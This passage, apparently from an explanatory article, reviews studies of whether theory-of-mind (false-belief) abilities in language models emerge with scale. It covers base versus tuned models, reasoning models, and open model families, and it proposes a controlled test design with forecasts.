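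The two groups took slightly different tests, however. The tuned models answered questions, as the children did, while the base models completed sentences. When van Duijn and colleagues asked a base model to explain why a character would look in a certain place, they first inserted the right answer, because the base models often went off topic. This gave the base models an advantage, but the researchers suspect that the unfamiliar format and the length of the prompts also kept some of the models' knowledge from appearing in their responses.

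Text-davinci-003 did badly on the false-belief stories in this study, though Kosinski had reported very high scores for it in early versions of his paper. Van Duijn and colleagues think this is probably because he had the model complete sentences, while they asked it open questions. If format can make that much difference to one model, a comparison between models tested in different formats can't isolate the effect of training.

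The children's level isn't a fixed standard either. On ordinary false-belief stories, the seven- and eight-year-olds averaged only 0.45 out of 1, although children usually pass such tests several years earlier. They read the stories on a screen and typed their answers, and two of the three points for each story were for explaining the character's behaviour. Three of the four base models scored higher than the children on these stories but lower on the average of all the tests. Whether a base model counts as having the ability therefore depends on which tests are included in the average.

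Larger models did not reliably perform better. FLAN-T5, with 11 billion parameters, beat Google's PaLM 2 models, which have an estimated 175 to 340 billion, on the harder stories about jokes and sarcasm. The researchers recommend testing models that differ in more than size and call for more openness about architecture and training.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave the 2023 tests to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. The models answered almost every question correctly, and all of them got full marks on the ordinary false-belief stories, including Claude with its reasoning switched off.

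Comparing Claude with and without reasoning is useful because both modes have the same number of parameters. On new versions of Ullman's altered stories, Claude earned 71 per cent of the points with reasoning and 50 per cent without it. On the statements about nested beliefs and the accompanying memory questions, it scored 100 per cent with reasoning and 92 per cent without it. These gains came from training and extra computation while answering. The developers built both modes into the same model, so Claude without reasoning is not the base model, and the difference can't show what the reasoning training as a whole added.

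In one task that Claude got wrong without reasoning, a man puts toys in a shoebox and labels it himself. Claude answered that he believes the box contains shoes, because the label reads "nike shoes". When asked why, it corrected its answer and gave a sound explanation. De Haan and colleagues gave it half marks. They argue that such models already have most of the skills the tasks require, and that reasoning training makes them more reliable at solving them.

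If they are right, a change in reliability could look like a new ability under a strict score. They also discuss results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025. On BigToM, which counts each answer separately, all 14 model settings scored between 94 and 99 per cent. On FANToM, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question of a given type correctly. On its strictest measure, GPT-4o scored 11 per cent and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 44 per cent. Llama 3.3 scored zero, though it scored 96 per cent on BigToM. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as in scoring, so the strict rule explains only part of the contrast.

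Training for reasoning wasn't enough for a high score on FANToM. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, scored 2 per cent or less on the strictest measure. De Haan and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for why the compact reasoning models did poorly. Size may be part of it, but these models also differ in how their developers trained them.

Results from a third benchmark, a collection of reworded false-belief stories, show why a study needs true-belief controls. The table gives o3-mini's scores at OpenAI's low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings.

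| Reasoning effort | False-belief questions right | True-belief questions right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

The two columns together show that, with more reasoning effort, the model increasingly predicted that characters were mistaken, whether they were or not. A researcher who tested only false beliefs would conclude that the ability became nearly perfect as effort increased, while one who looked only at the average would see no change.

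On two of the altered stories, no model earned full marks. In one, the container is transparent. In the other, someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, where a person coming back into the room would see it. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that the person would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve such stories by picturing the scene, whereas a model has to work it out from words. In support of this, Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study by Pi and colleagues in which spelling out what a character could see removed many of the errors on Ullman's stories. Some failures may therefore come from missing knowledge about objects rather than an inability to follow beliefs.

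### Families of open models

Commercial models rarely allow a clean comparison of sizes, but several research groups publish families of models for this purpose, sometimes with copies saved during training. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) claims that the ability to follow a character's beliefs "appears sharply with scale". The researchers gave models stories in which a character can see only one of two painters at work, and asked what colour the character believes an object to be. By the researchers' criterion, three models with 3 billion parameters failed and three with 7 billion succeeded.

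To pass, a model had to do well whether the painter the character saw came first or last in the story. The study compared two sizes from the same family only for Qwen. The 3-billion Qwen model got 87 per cent of the answers right, where guessing would give 50, but its accuracy was 28 points higher when that painter came last. If each order made up half of the stories, it got almost everything right when that painter came last and about 73 per cent right when that painter came first. A model with those scores has much of the ability and a bias towards the last colour mentioned. Calling it a failure treats partial ability as no ability, and two sizes are too few to show a sharp change.

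Trott and other researchers also repeated the study of Sean's book on a larger scale in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), testing 41 openly available models from five families. They chose open models partly because most developers of closed models don't disclose how much text they trained on, and testing a theory about learning from language requires that figure. According to *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), one of the best models in that comparison was OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. It is far smaller than GPT-3, so more recent training can evidently make up for a great deal of size.

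*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* tracks false-belief accuracy through training, using saved copies of OLMo 2 models and of Pythia models with roughly the same numbers of parameters. The Pythia models had seen about a tenth as much text. The gains in accuracy depended on both model size and the amount of text. This is better evidence than a list of commercial releases because it separates size from amount of text, which usually grow together, though the two families also learned from different text.

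*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports false-belief results for every copy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saved during training, and for 50 evenly spaced copies at each of the family's sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores varied considerably from one copy to another, so a researcher who tests only the finished model at each size could mistake an unusually good or bad final copy for an effect of size. A single random seed could mislead in much the same way in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

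Small models can also learn more about beliefs than their scores on ordinary tests suggest. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained transformers only on questions about what one character believes, then asked them what one character thinks another believes. Their main model, with 0.37 billion parameters, got between 56 and 79 per cent of these harder questions right, depending on how complicated the scene was. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would get about 33 per cent right.

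The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 0.08 to 1.1 billion parameters. Accuracy rose gradually with size and levelled off above 80 per cent among the largest models. There was no sharp drop among the smallest, and so no threshold in this range. But the researchers trained every model directly on false-belief stories, whereas Kosinski's claim is about an ability that arises as an unplanned by-product. The experiment shows that a small network can have such an ability, but not how large a network must be to acquire it from ordinary text.

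### A test that could support "emerged with scale"

To test whether the ability to track false beliefs emerges with scale in Wei and colleagues' sense, researchers would need one model family with at least six sizes, each about twice the last, so that no 26-fold gap could hide the change. All the models would have to train on the same text in the same order. The researchers would test several copies saved near the end of each training run, and ideally train each size from more than one random seed, to see how much the scores vary by chance.

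The effect of further training needs to be tested separately from the effect of size. Researchers could test every size as a base model, then give every size the same instruction tuning and test it again. If tuning helped the large models but not the small ones, this would show that the ability requires both size and tuning. The questions would have to be worded the same way in every test. Asking what is actually in the bag would identify models that can't follow the story or the format. Those models' wrong answers about Sam would reveal little about whether they can reason about beliefs.

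Researchers would write several hundred tasks with varied structures, because a hundred versions of one story are weak evidence about other situations. They would include true-belief controls and reversed copies in each task, and state outright anything a reader would normally need to picture. They would report both a strict score, which records whether a model got every answer in a set right, and a graded score for the same answers. The graded score could be the change in the probability of "chocolate" between the false-belief story and its control.

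Researchers have to make the forecast before the largest models are available. Suppose the graded score is 2, 9, 17 and 24 points for models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. If the score keeps rising at the same rate with each doubling in size, it will be about 31 points at 16 billion and 39 at 32 billion. The researchers would publish those predictions with a margin of error, then test the two larger models. They could also use the smaller models to estimate how often mistakes occur together, and from that predict the strict score, even while it was still zero.

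If the graded score stayed at zero in the small models and rose in the large ones, with the controls passed and the training held constant, the ability would have emerged with scale. If the larger models also beat the published forecast by far more than its margin, the change would have been unpredictable by that method. A steady rise that matched the forecast would show that the ability grows with size, but it would be evidence against the claim that nobody could have predicted it.
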